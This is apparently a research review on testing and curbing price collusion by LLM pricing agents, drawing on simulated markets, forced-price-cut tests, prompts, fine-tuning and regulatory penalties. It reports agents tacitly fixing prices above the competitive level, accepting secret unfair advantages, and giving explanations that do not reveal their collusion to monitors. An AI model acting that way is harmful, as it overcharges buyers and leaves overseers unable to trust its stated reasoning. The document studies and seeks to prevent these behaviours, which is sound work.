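To find the competitive price, the tester repeatedly calculates each seller's best reply to the other's price until neither can earn more by changing its own. If one seller charges 1.92, the other earns most at 1.66. The best reply to 1.66 is 1.55, the best reply to that is 1.51, and the prices settle at 1.47, the Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, 1.92, maximizes the sellers' joint profit. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22.3 a round at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price.

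Researchers then place the observed price on a scale between the two:

(observed price − competitive price)/(monopoly price − competitive price)

This index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. A price of 1.70 gives an index of 0.51. Using profits instead of prices in the same formula gives a profit index.

A tester needs to measure both prices and profits, because prices can rise so far that the sellers' own profits fall. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano set all four prices, they averaged 2.62, and so many customers stayed away that the profit index was −0.15. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, but someone who looked only at profits might have concluded that the sellers were competing fiercely.

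High prices can also be a sign of incompetence. If a model can't price well without competitors, its high prices when it has them are weak evidence of collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested five language models in a market with no competitors. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price, so they used it for their main experiment.

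### How language models price by default

Calvano and colleagues studied programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of keeping a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to. Fish and colleagues point out that sceptics doubted firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them, but language models don't need that training.

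In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next round. The agents were not told the demand formula or that their competitor was software, and they could not send messages.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both cases. They were much higher under the first set, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Under the second, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

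The remark gave the agents no new information. Fresh agents with either set of instructions always answered yes when asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The difference came from what the instructions emphasized, and a shopkeeper could easily choose the more harmful wording without meaning to.

Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken collusion, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

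Newer models still set high prices. In February 2026 the researchers ran the version with the profitability reminder on GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. Average profit was 27.2, which is 43 per cent of the way from competition to monopoly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also saw seller agents drift into high prices, and found that warnings in the instructions often did not stop them.

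The wording of instructions also affects how agents bid. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Competing bidders should offer almost the full value. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits each kept 11.5 per cent of the value, so the auctioneer received about 77 per cent. Agents told that higher bids win more often each kept less than 1 per cent.

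Firms increasingly let software write their delegates' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had one language model repeatedly revise the guidance shared by two pricing agents, using the results of earlier markets. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. The revised guidance also worked in new markets. If a principal lets software rewrite a delegate's instructions after testing the delegate, the principal would therefore have to test it again.

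### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone don't show whether anyone is enforcing them. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) therefore copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. They then let the copy run normally and compare it with the original.

Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.81 and earn 32.8 a round. In the copy, one seller has to charge 1.63 for one round, and earns 36.7. If its rival ignores the cut, the seller gains 3.9. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round, when the first seller has gone back to 1.81, the first seller earns only 23.0 in that round. That is 9.8 less than it would have earned without the cut, so it loses 5.9 over the two rounds.

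In this market, even a seller who cares only about this round's profit would match 29% to 44% of a competitor's price cut. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement only if it is larger than that and the original cut loses money overall.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could differ by chance. To reduce this problem, Tran and Yu give both copies the same random numbers. When they ran the models themselves, the answers in unaltered copies matched at least 94 per cent of the time. When they used models through OpenAI's service, the answers matched less than half the time, which made those results noisier.

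One way to check the test is to run it on agents whose instructions are known. Agents told to punish should show up as punishers, and agents told to care only about the current round should not. Another check is to multiply all costs and prices by ten, as if the market had switched currency. Competing sellers and cartels would both multiply their prices by ten, so the index should stay the same. It changed for six of the seven untrained agents that Tran and Yu checked with their own instructions, which suggests that those agents were drawn to particular numbers rather than following a strategy.

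Tran and Yu trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that earn more. When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to set its price a fixed amount above its cost, whatever its rival charged, and ended up near the competitive price. Against a tit-for-tat rival, which copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price, it learned to match the cuts. The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with two other agents for comparison.

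| Pair of agents | Profit index | Rival's reply per unit of the forced cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit for tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The agents in the third and fourth rows charge about 2.00, twice their cost, and earn nearly the same profits. But if a seller in the third row cut its price by 10 per cent, its rival would not respond. Each agent in that row had learned to act as if its copy would punish a price cut, although the copy never would. Prices in the third row would fall if one firm replaced its agent with one more willing to try lower prices. An agent from the fourth row would match the new agent's cuts.

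Even the enforcement in the fourth row is weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and a seller could still profit from a price cut of up to 5 per cent. The agents had learned to match cuts to cope with a cheat, and this happened to support high prices once they were paired with copies of themselves. That could matter if competing firms buy the same model.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Someone who defined collusion by punishment alone would count all eight sessions as collusive.

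Forcing a price cut is a more reliable test than looking for patterns in past prices. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to charge less after its competitor charged less, and took this as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that optimized only for the current round and so had no reason to punish. However, a one-round cut can miss an agent that retaliates only after repeated cheating.

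### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that sellers can keep prices high even when neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Suppose two shops sell the same book, which costs them nothing to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper shop at any price up to 100. Competition would push the price down to almost zero.

Now let the first shop draw its price at random each day. It charges exactly 100 on 37 per cent of days. On the others it charges between 37 and 100, and it sets the odds so that the chance of its charging more than any price p in that range is 37/p. The second shop sells only when it is cheaper, so at a price of p it earns, on average:

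p × 37/p = 37

Every price from 37 to just under 100 is equally profitable for the second shop. If the first shop changes the odds slightly, prices near 100 become the second shop's best choice, and a program that learns from experience will settle there. The second shop then sells on 37 per cent of days at nearly 100, and the first sells on the other 63 per cent at an average of about 58. Each earns about 37 a day, and customers pay 74 on average.

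The first shop could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the second. But the second shop's program would respond to the lost sales by lowering its price, the first would have to follow, and both would end up near zero. The first shop therefore has good reason to stick to its random prices, even though its rival has made no threat.

Forcing one shop to cut its price for a day would reveal almost nothing here. If the second shop charged 50, the first would go on drawing prices as before. If the first shop charged 40, the second shop's long record of which prices sell would barely change. A tester who looked only for punishment would clear both shops, although their customers pay 74 for a book that would be almost free under competition.

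Faulty learning can have a similar effect. Tran and Yu simulated a stock market in which traders who know an asset's value earn more as a group if each places smaller orders. Two Q-learning traders kept their orders almost as small as a cartel would and gained a little under half of a cartel's extra profit. Yet neither reacted when the other placed a larger order. They had stopped trying large orders after a few lost money through bad luck.

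Lee's four-seller markets may be another case. Claude and Gemini agents settled near the monopoly price within about 30 rounds. After that, an agent newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round only about one time in five. Lee did not force any price cuts, so we don't know how the agents would have responded to a cut larger than the ones they made themselves.

Researchers disagree about what to call such outcomes. Tran and Yu call prices collusive only if someone enforces them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, look at whether prices settle above the competitive level, because high prices harm consumers whatever the sellers' reasoning. Delegates should be judged first by the harm they cause. Customers in the third and fourth rows of the table overpay by the same amount, and a criterion based on punishment would protect only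 some of them. The forced cut is still useful because it helps show what would bring prices down. If agents punish cuts, someone has to stop the punishment, but if they have only stopped experimenting, making them try lower prices may be enough.

### Reading the agents' explanations

Searching language models' explanations for talk of collusion can give the wrong answer, and it would have done so with the short plans that Lee's agents wrote. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stuck at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome that nobody had reason to leave. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, but the agents there described the result as tacit collusion. GPT-5 nano almost never wrote about colluding or cooperating,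 although customers in its markets were worse off than under a monopoly.

Written threats are no more reliable. In Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it did match price cuts. Other pricing agents also wrote about price wars but never started one. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and concluded that monitoring their stated reasoning cannot by itself guard against collusion.

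The explanations still have some influence on what agents do. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of their experiment, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. A tester can use this method to check whether a particular thought affects prices, which is more informative than counting how often it appears.

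Asking an agent directly whether it would collude is of little use. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into a cartel, it answered no and added that this would be illegal. Yet the same model, GPT-4, had set prices close to the monopoly level.

### More sellers and different models

Economists generally expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. They also varied how patient the agents were and how much each knew about its competitor's past prices.

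| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
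| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |

Two agents that valued only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, so the instructions about patience worked as intended. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, though they took longer to settle. Part of that difference may come from measuring the increase against the competitive price, which usually falls as sellers join, so the same price counts as a larger increase.

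Having four sellers does not ensure competitive prices. Lee's markets also had four, and when all of them used Claude, prices averaged more than 40 per cent above the competitive level. When all four used DeepSeek, prices averaged about 13 per cent above it, close to Keppo and colleagues' 11 per cent. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the number of sellers.

Lee tested 11 combinations of four model families, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows seven of them. Consumer surplus is scaled so that 0 is what buyers get under monopoly and 1 is what they get under competition.

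| Who sets the four prices | Average price | Profit index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with a single model, although different models might be expected to find it harder to coordinate because each would be worse at predicting the others. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had three times the profit index of a market with four DeepSeek sellers. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model average. The other differences between mixed and single-model markets were too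 uncertain to rely on individually, because Lee made several comparisons and some would look large by chance.

Lee attributes much of the pattern to the agents' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher ones. If this explanation is right, the same agents should settle at a lower price when they start at a low one, which a tester could easily check.

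The seller that keeps the price up may gain least from it. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given their two different sets of instructions, the agent that charged less also earned more. An investigator who looks for the firm with the largest profits may therefore find one that only followed another firm's pricing.

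These were the providers' cheapest models, with reasoning turned down as far as possible, so the ranking is weak evidence about stronger versions. But the results show that a principal can't judge a delegate by testing it only against copies of itself.

### Agents that can send messages

The pricing agents described so far could communicate only through their prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes an auction in which agents could also chat. Each game had three buyers and three sellers and lasted eight rounds, and each agent aimed to maximize its own profit. The instructions explained how to send messages but did not suggest coordinating, and messaging was optional.

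Sellers based on each of the 13 models tried to form cartels in at least some games. They proposed minimum prices, asked one another not to undercut, and took turns making the best sale. Another AI model, o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. It gave a score of 7 or more to 75 per cent of games with Grok 4 and 19 per cent of games with Grok 3 Beta.

The messages are clear evidence that the agents tried to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable. They depend on scoring by o3, one of the models tested, and they don't show how much more the buyers paid. When sellers could no longer write to one another, o3 still gave high scores to games in which a seller and a buyer agreed on a price, which may break the rules of a sealed auction but is ordinary bargaining in most markets.

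Agents may also collude when someone else offers them the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, ten of twelve models accepted a secret advantage over other players at least 98 per cent of the time, even though the offer described it as unfair to the others. Many acknowledged the unfairness in their explanations and accepted anyway. The two models that refused became willing when the offer used a neutral description instead. The experiments used games rather than markets, but they suggest that a tester should offer the same opportunity in several wordings before concluding that a delegate would refuse it.

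Delegates can collude without sending each other messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A Chinese-language summary by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, says that the agents could coordinate on prices through public signals, without direct contact.

### From simulations to real markets

In a simulation, the tester knows the demand formula and every seller's costs, so the benchmarks are exact. An investigator of a real market has to estimate both, and even a small error can mislead them. Suppose the two sellers' true cost is 1.20 but the investigator believes it is 1.00. Competition would produce a price of 1.65. The investigator would compare that price with the benchmarks for a cost of 1.00, which are 1.47 and 1.92, get an index of 0.40, and wrongly suspect collusion.

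No one can copy a real market and rerun it, either. A firm can cut its price for a day and watch its rivals, but it can't know what they would have charged otherwise, because everyone's costs might have fallen that morning. Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market for the delegate or comparing price cuts across similar real markets, though they expect less precise answers from either method.

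The simulated markets also leave out much of what normally limits a cartel. No new firm enters when prices are high, no large customer negotiates a discount, and no manager overrules a price that looks absurd. If a real seller using Gemini were stuck at a price of 3.00 and earning less than half of what it would under competition, someone would probably notice. But real firms also have opportunities to collude that the simulated ones lack, because their managers can talk to each other and the firms may buy their software from the same supplier.

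Evidence from real markets is therefore important, though harder to interpret. Margins at German petrol stations rose where both local rivals had adopted pricing software but, as Lee notes, not where only one had. This suggests that the programs' effect on each other mattered, as we would expect from the simulations, but it doesn't show how they kept margins high.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. When Tran and Yu added a single reference price to the instructions of 19 trained agents, 12 of them kept to that price instead of the one they had learned. A principal who changes the model, its instructions or the market it works in can't assume that an earlier result still applies.

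## Building the rule into a delegate

A principal who dislikes the test results has to change the delegate or the conditions it works in. The most promising rule so far is to compete normally and hold back only if restraint by all the delegates would raise everyone's combined gains and leave outsiders no worse off. To implement this rule, a designer has to decide where in the system to put it, which outsiders it names, which benchmark it uses, and what the delegate does when it can't tell whether it is in a commons or a market.

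### Writing the rule into the prompt

The easiest place to put the rule is the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives. Most of the evidence that this works comes from commons problems. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) reports that agents in GovSim, a 2024 simulation with a shared lake, did significantly better when they reasoned about what would happen if everyone acted alike. The models in that experiment are now old. In 2026 Samoylenko compared agents told to maximize their own payoff with agents given Kantian instructions, in a game where they shared limited computing resources. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning, but the results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and in some cases weaker models seemed to do better than stronger ones.

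A model can also cooperate without following the rule. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. With no special instructions, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for human subjects. When the prompt told it to consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player did the same, the figure was 99 per cent. When the prompt told it to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated almost every time the other player had cooperated first, although defecting would have given it a higher payoff.

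One of the six sets of payoffs shows that the agent had not learned the rule from the moral prompt. Mutual cooperation paid 45 each, but if the first player cooperated and the second defected, the first got 10 and the second got 90. Players with an equal chance of either role would prefer everyone to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, since that pays 50 on average. The prompted agent still cooperated as second mover 98 per cent of the time, so it seems to have treated the instruction as a request to be nice.

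None of these studies gave agents the same universalization prompt in both a commons and a market, so they can't show whether a prompt that saves the lake would also produce a cartel. The experiment would be easy to run. The tester would use the payoff q(12 − Q) throughout and describe the game once as the small lake, whose fish sell at a fixed world price, and once as the two-seller market. An agent that follows its prompt should help to produce these totals:

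| Prompt | Total on small lake | Total in two-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 8 | 8 |
| Do what you would want both participants to do | 6 | 6 |
| Hold back only if general restraint raises the combined gains and leaves outsiders no worse off | 6 | 8 |

If the third prompt gave 6 in both columns, the agent would be ignoring buyers. If it gave 8 in both, the agent would be refusing to conserve fish.

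### Training the rule into the model

Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral, using 400 examples for each. Each example was a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own payoffs and a worked solution. For the moral version, they calculated the answers from the *homo moralis* formula with κ = ½, which gives self-interest and universalization equal weight.

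Within the games, this worked better than prompting. The moral agent always cooperated as second mover in five of the six cases. In the sixth, where universalization favours defecting second, it cooperated only 32 per cent of the time. The training was imprecise, though. Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the agents' choices, and it rose from 0.05 to 0.41 in the moral version. It also rose to 0.17 in the self-interested version, even though that version's training examples assumed a κ of 0.

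They then put the agents in the pricing market used in earlier experiments, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They ran each pair of identical agents three times for 300 rounds with each of the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. One prompt stressed profitability, and the other stressed undercutting and encouraged risky experiments. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

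| Agents | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Mixed pair: the self-interested agent | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Mixed pair: the moral agent | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The moral agents charged the least with either prompt, and with the undercutting prompt they charged less than competing sellers would. Theory predicts the opposite. If both sellers have the same κ, the *homo moralis* formula gives this equilibrium price:

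p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − (1 + κ)w)

Here w is the share of customers who buy from each seller, which depends on the price. The solution is a price of 1.473 at κ = 0, about 1.71 at κ = ½ and 1.925 at κ = 1. We should expect moral sellers to charge more than self-interested ones because the formula counts only the two sellers.

With the estimated κ of 0.41, the predicted price is 1.66, close to the 1.639 that the moral agents charged under the profitability prompt. The match looks like a coincidence, because the self-interested agents charged 1.726 under the same prompt, far above the prediction for sellers with little or no Kantian concern.

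### Why the moral agents charged less

Lu and colleagues suggest that a price below the competitive level is consistent with favouring outcomes that could be universalized. That would make sense if the agents had considered buyers' interests, but their training examples included no instruction to do so.

A simpler explanation is that the agents weren't applying the formula at all. Each training example opened with standing instructions that described the moral concern and its weight. In the pricing test, the agents were instead told that they were helpful pricing assistants and that long-run profit was the top priority.

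The training may also have changed the model in ways the formula doesn't describe. After fine-tuning, its score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Universalizing in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives no reason to expect that rise. Perhaps the examples strengthened a general habit of behaving well, which in a shop might mean charging modest prices. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it.

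Price rigidity probably played a part too. The moral agents rarely changed their prices once they had settled. An agent that tries low prices early, as the undercutting prompt encourages, and then stops experimenting will keep its prices low whether or not it cares about others. At a price of 1.436, each seller earns about 20.7 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price, so no profit-seeking seller would choose to stay there.

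Finally, each average comes from only three runs. The last 20 prices in a run are close to one another because the agents have mostly stopped changing them, so each average carries little more information than three observations. Chance could easily explain a gap of 0.037 below the competitive price, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap of 0.2 between the untrained and moral agents with the profitability prompt.

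The missing instructions and the rigid prices seem the most likely causes. A tester could check both by restoring the instructions, starting the agents at a high price and giving the same agents a fishery to manage. Until someone does, the experiment is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning can lower prices, but weak evidence that universalization protects buyers.

In the mixed pairs, the moral agent charged slightly more than the self-interested agent. At the average prices under the profitability prompt, the moral agent would make a profit of about 28.5 a round and the self-interested agent about 30.5, so a principal would again prefer its rival to have the moral delegate.

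### A program that learns by universalizing

Bharadwaj and colleagues built universalization into Kant-Q, a form of Q-learning. An ordinary Q-learner updates its profit estimates after every round, but a Kant-Q agent updates them only when a signal indicates that every agent chose the same action. It therefore learns how profitable each action is when everyone takes it, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

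They proved that in symmetric games all the agents' estimates settle on the same values, which lead to the action each agent would want everyone to take. In experiments, the agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, in groups of up to 200, sustained the GovSim fishery with equal catches. That many agents would almost never all choose the same action by chance, so they have to share their random experiments.

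The proof also covers the two-seller market. A Kant-Q agent sees the state of the game, its own reward and the matching signal, all of which could be the same in the fishery and in the market. If 3 is an available output, two Kant-Q sellers will each learn to produce 3, the cartel output, and better training would only make this more reliable.

The method has two weaknesses that partly protect buyers. A single ordinary competitor can exploit it by defecting. Sellers also need a signal of whether their actions matched, which might give a court the evidence of contact that is missing when delegates only read each other's prices.

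### Changing the rules of the market

A designer can also keep the delegates as they are and change the consequences of holding back. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three such remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same pricing market and with the same two prompts, running each combination seven times.

The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second imitated a court that awards damages. The program added up each seller's overcharges from round to round, multiplied the total by an assumed chance of detection, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The assumed chance was higher the further the average price rose above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profit, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The third remedy added another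 seller, which chose its prices at random around 1.47.

| Remedy | Average price, profitability prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 |

The competitive price is 1.473 in the first three rows and about 1.38 in the last. With the profitability prompt, the warning removed a little over half of the excess and the damages removed most of the rest. By the end, the average deduction was under 5 per cent of gross profit. The third seller pushed prices below the competitive level, which Garra does not regard as an ideal target. The experiment used one model and few runs, so the ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the exact prices.

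In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in which two firms chose how much to make of two products. They tested three models in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored public market data for warning signs and applied published penalties. The penalties rose from a warning to a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms could earn back their good standing.

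Severe collusion, as the study measured it, occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with penalties. The ban seemed to backfire with GPT-5 Mini, whose average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 4. The penalties lowered the score in all six pairings. They were enforced often, with at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs and 427 fines in all.

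These results show that penalties change behaviour, but not that buyers gained. The study's collusion score measures how far each firm specialized in one product and how concentrated each product's sales became. Specialization can be harmless when each firm makes one of the products more cheaply. In the earlier experiment that the study was meant to replicate, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms often settled on about 80 units of the cheaper one and 5 of the other. Although this divided the market, the demand formula in the paper gives a price of 57.5 for both products, which is lower than the 63.3 or so that independent firms would charge.

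A price-based penalty would have avoided that mistake, but in a fishery it could penalize conservation. When the fishers on the regional lake fish less so that the stock can recover, the price rises at first and falls only later, so damages calculated each year would punish them in the early years. Adding a third seller would be worse, because it would put another boat on the lake. One warning sign in *Institutional AI* is that firms change their quantities in the same direction at the same time, which fishers also do when they adopt a catch limit.

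According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion only if its probability multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-seller market, a cartel raises each firm's profit from 16 to 18 a round, a gain of 2. A fine of 35 per cent of the cartel profit is 6.3, so it deters only if the chance of paying it is at least 32 per cent. If the fine is 75 per cent, the chance needs to be only about 15 per cent.

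Other changes to the rules help agents cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, an experiment in which six language models played one another in cooperation problems. On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates fully, they scored 0.07 without such changes. The score rose to 0.59 when they could meet repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that moved payments between them.

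Tewolde also reports a proof that each of these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to a Nash equilibrium. Both the catch limit on the small lake and the two-seller cartel are such outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues are still studying whether the mechanisms also help agents collude against third parties. An operator who offers contracts to agents should therefore check each contract's effect on outsiders before enforcing it.

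Who can apply such rules depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organization governs, shared environments where several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm can impose a rule on all its own delegates, and an online marketplace can impose one on every seller that uses it. On the open internet, a principal controls only its own delegate and has to rely on the law to constrain the others.

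It is probably best to combine the prompt with market penalties. The prompt can specify who the outsiders are, which a penalty cannot do. Penalties can restrain a delegate whose principal never wanted the rule. Fine-tuning could make the prompt's effect more stable, but nobody outside can easily check what a model has learned from it.

### Naming the outsiders and the benchmark

An instruction to "consider everyone affected" leaves the delegate to decide who is affected, and the two-seller market with polluted neighbours shows how much can go wrong if the delegate misses a group. The designer should name each group and specify which number measures how well that group is doing.

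| Setting | Outsiders to name | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small lake, fixed world price | Local people who use the lake | Stock of fish |
| Regional lake | Present buyers, later buyers, future fishers | Price and stock over several years |
| Shared network link | Other users, customers of the participants | Delay and quality of service |
| Two-seller market | Buyers, rivals shut out by the arrangement | Price, amount sold, quality |
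| Auction | The seller, bidders outside the ring | Winning bid, who gets the item |

The benchmark should be a number that someone other than the participants has set in advance. If the delegate works it out from recent prices, a cartel can raise the benchmark by raising its prices. Suppose the benchmark in the two-seller market is last month's price, and the delegate may charge up to 1 per cent above it. The sellers can then move from the competitive price of 4 to the cartel price of 6 in 41 months without breaking the rule.

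The instructions also need to define "the same" action. Sloev and Lianos argue that anyone applying Kantian equilibrium should state how they represent the players' choices, because a different representation can change the result. On a lake with fast and slow boats, it matters whether everyone cuts their fishing days or their catch by a tenth. A fishing delegate should not be free to choose whichever version suits its principal.

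### When the delegate cannot tell

A delegate that sees only its profit cannot tell the small lake from the two-seller market. A principal can often solve this by giving the delegate prices and quantities separately, so it can check whether the price changes when the total quantity does.

If it is still unsure, it can compare the risks. Let c be the probability that it is on the lake. General restraint raises total surplus by 4 there and lowers it by 10 in the market, so it raises the total on average only if

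4c ≥ 10(1 − c)

So c must be at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A delegate that puts more weight on protecting outsiders should demand more certainty. Under a strict veto, even a small chance of harming buyers would rule out restraint.

The sensible default is therefore to compete and ask the principal for information. In the two-seller market, this does society no harm. On a lake close to collapse, it could be disastrous, because a court can't restore a fish stock the way it can make a cartel repay its customers. The delegate should always stay within any public limit and report signs of depletion to its principal and to whoever manages the resource.

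The delegate could also hold back on its own for a few rounds. If one firm on the small lake drops to 3 boat-days while the other stays at 4, the first earns 15 instead of 16. That loss is small, and holding back requires no agreement with a rival. The restraint should have an end date, because the same cut in a market raises the price from 4 to 5.

### What the rule costs the principal

In the two-seller market, the profit a firm gives up by using such a delegate depends on how much its rival produces and whether the rival retaliates.

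| Rival | Delegate holds back to 3 | Delegate competes |
|---|---|---|
| Produces 3, retaliates for ever if undercut | 18 a round | 20.25 once, then 16 a round |
| Always produces 3 | 18 a round | 20.25 a round |
| Always produces 4 | 15 a round | 16 a round |

The rule costs money only in the first row, and only if the principal cares enough about the future. When each round is worth 90 per cent of the one before, joining the cartel is worth 180 in total and competing is worth 164.25, about 9 per cent less. For a very patient principal, the loss approaches one ninth. When each round is worth half the one before, competing is slightly better, at 36.25 against 36.

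Legal risk can make competing more profitable than colluding, even for patient principals. In American courts, customers can recover three times what a cartel overcharged them. Each seller's customers overpay by 6 a round, so the tripled damages are 18 for every round in which the seller gained 2. If the chance of paying them is greater than one in nine, the expected damages exceed the gain. But if two delegates reach the cartel price without any agreement that a court would recognize, that chance may be close to zero.

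On the small lake, the rule makes money for the principal because it allows the restraint that raises each firm's profit from 16 to 18. On the regional lake, it lets the fishers cut their effort to 0.35 but no further, which gives them a joint profit of 0.081. That is more than the zero profit they would make from unrestrained use, but a third less than the 0.121 they would earn as a cartel by cutting effort to 0.18.

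A fishing firm therefore has good reason to install the rule voluntarily, but a patient seller with a rival willing to collude does not. This is the main argument for enforcing the rule across the market as well as building it into the delegate. If every seller faces the same penalties, no principal can gain by buying a less scrupulous delegate.

### Signs that the rule has failed

A delegate whose prompt simply bans coordination may be too strict and refuse a catch limit that would save the fish stock and harm nobody. The signs are a falling stock and refusals that mention agreements or quotas but no outsiders. A tester can offer the delegate the same limit twice, once with a fixed fish price and once with a price that rises as the catch falls. The delegate should accept the first offer and look closely at the second.

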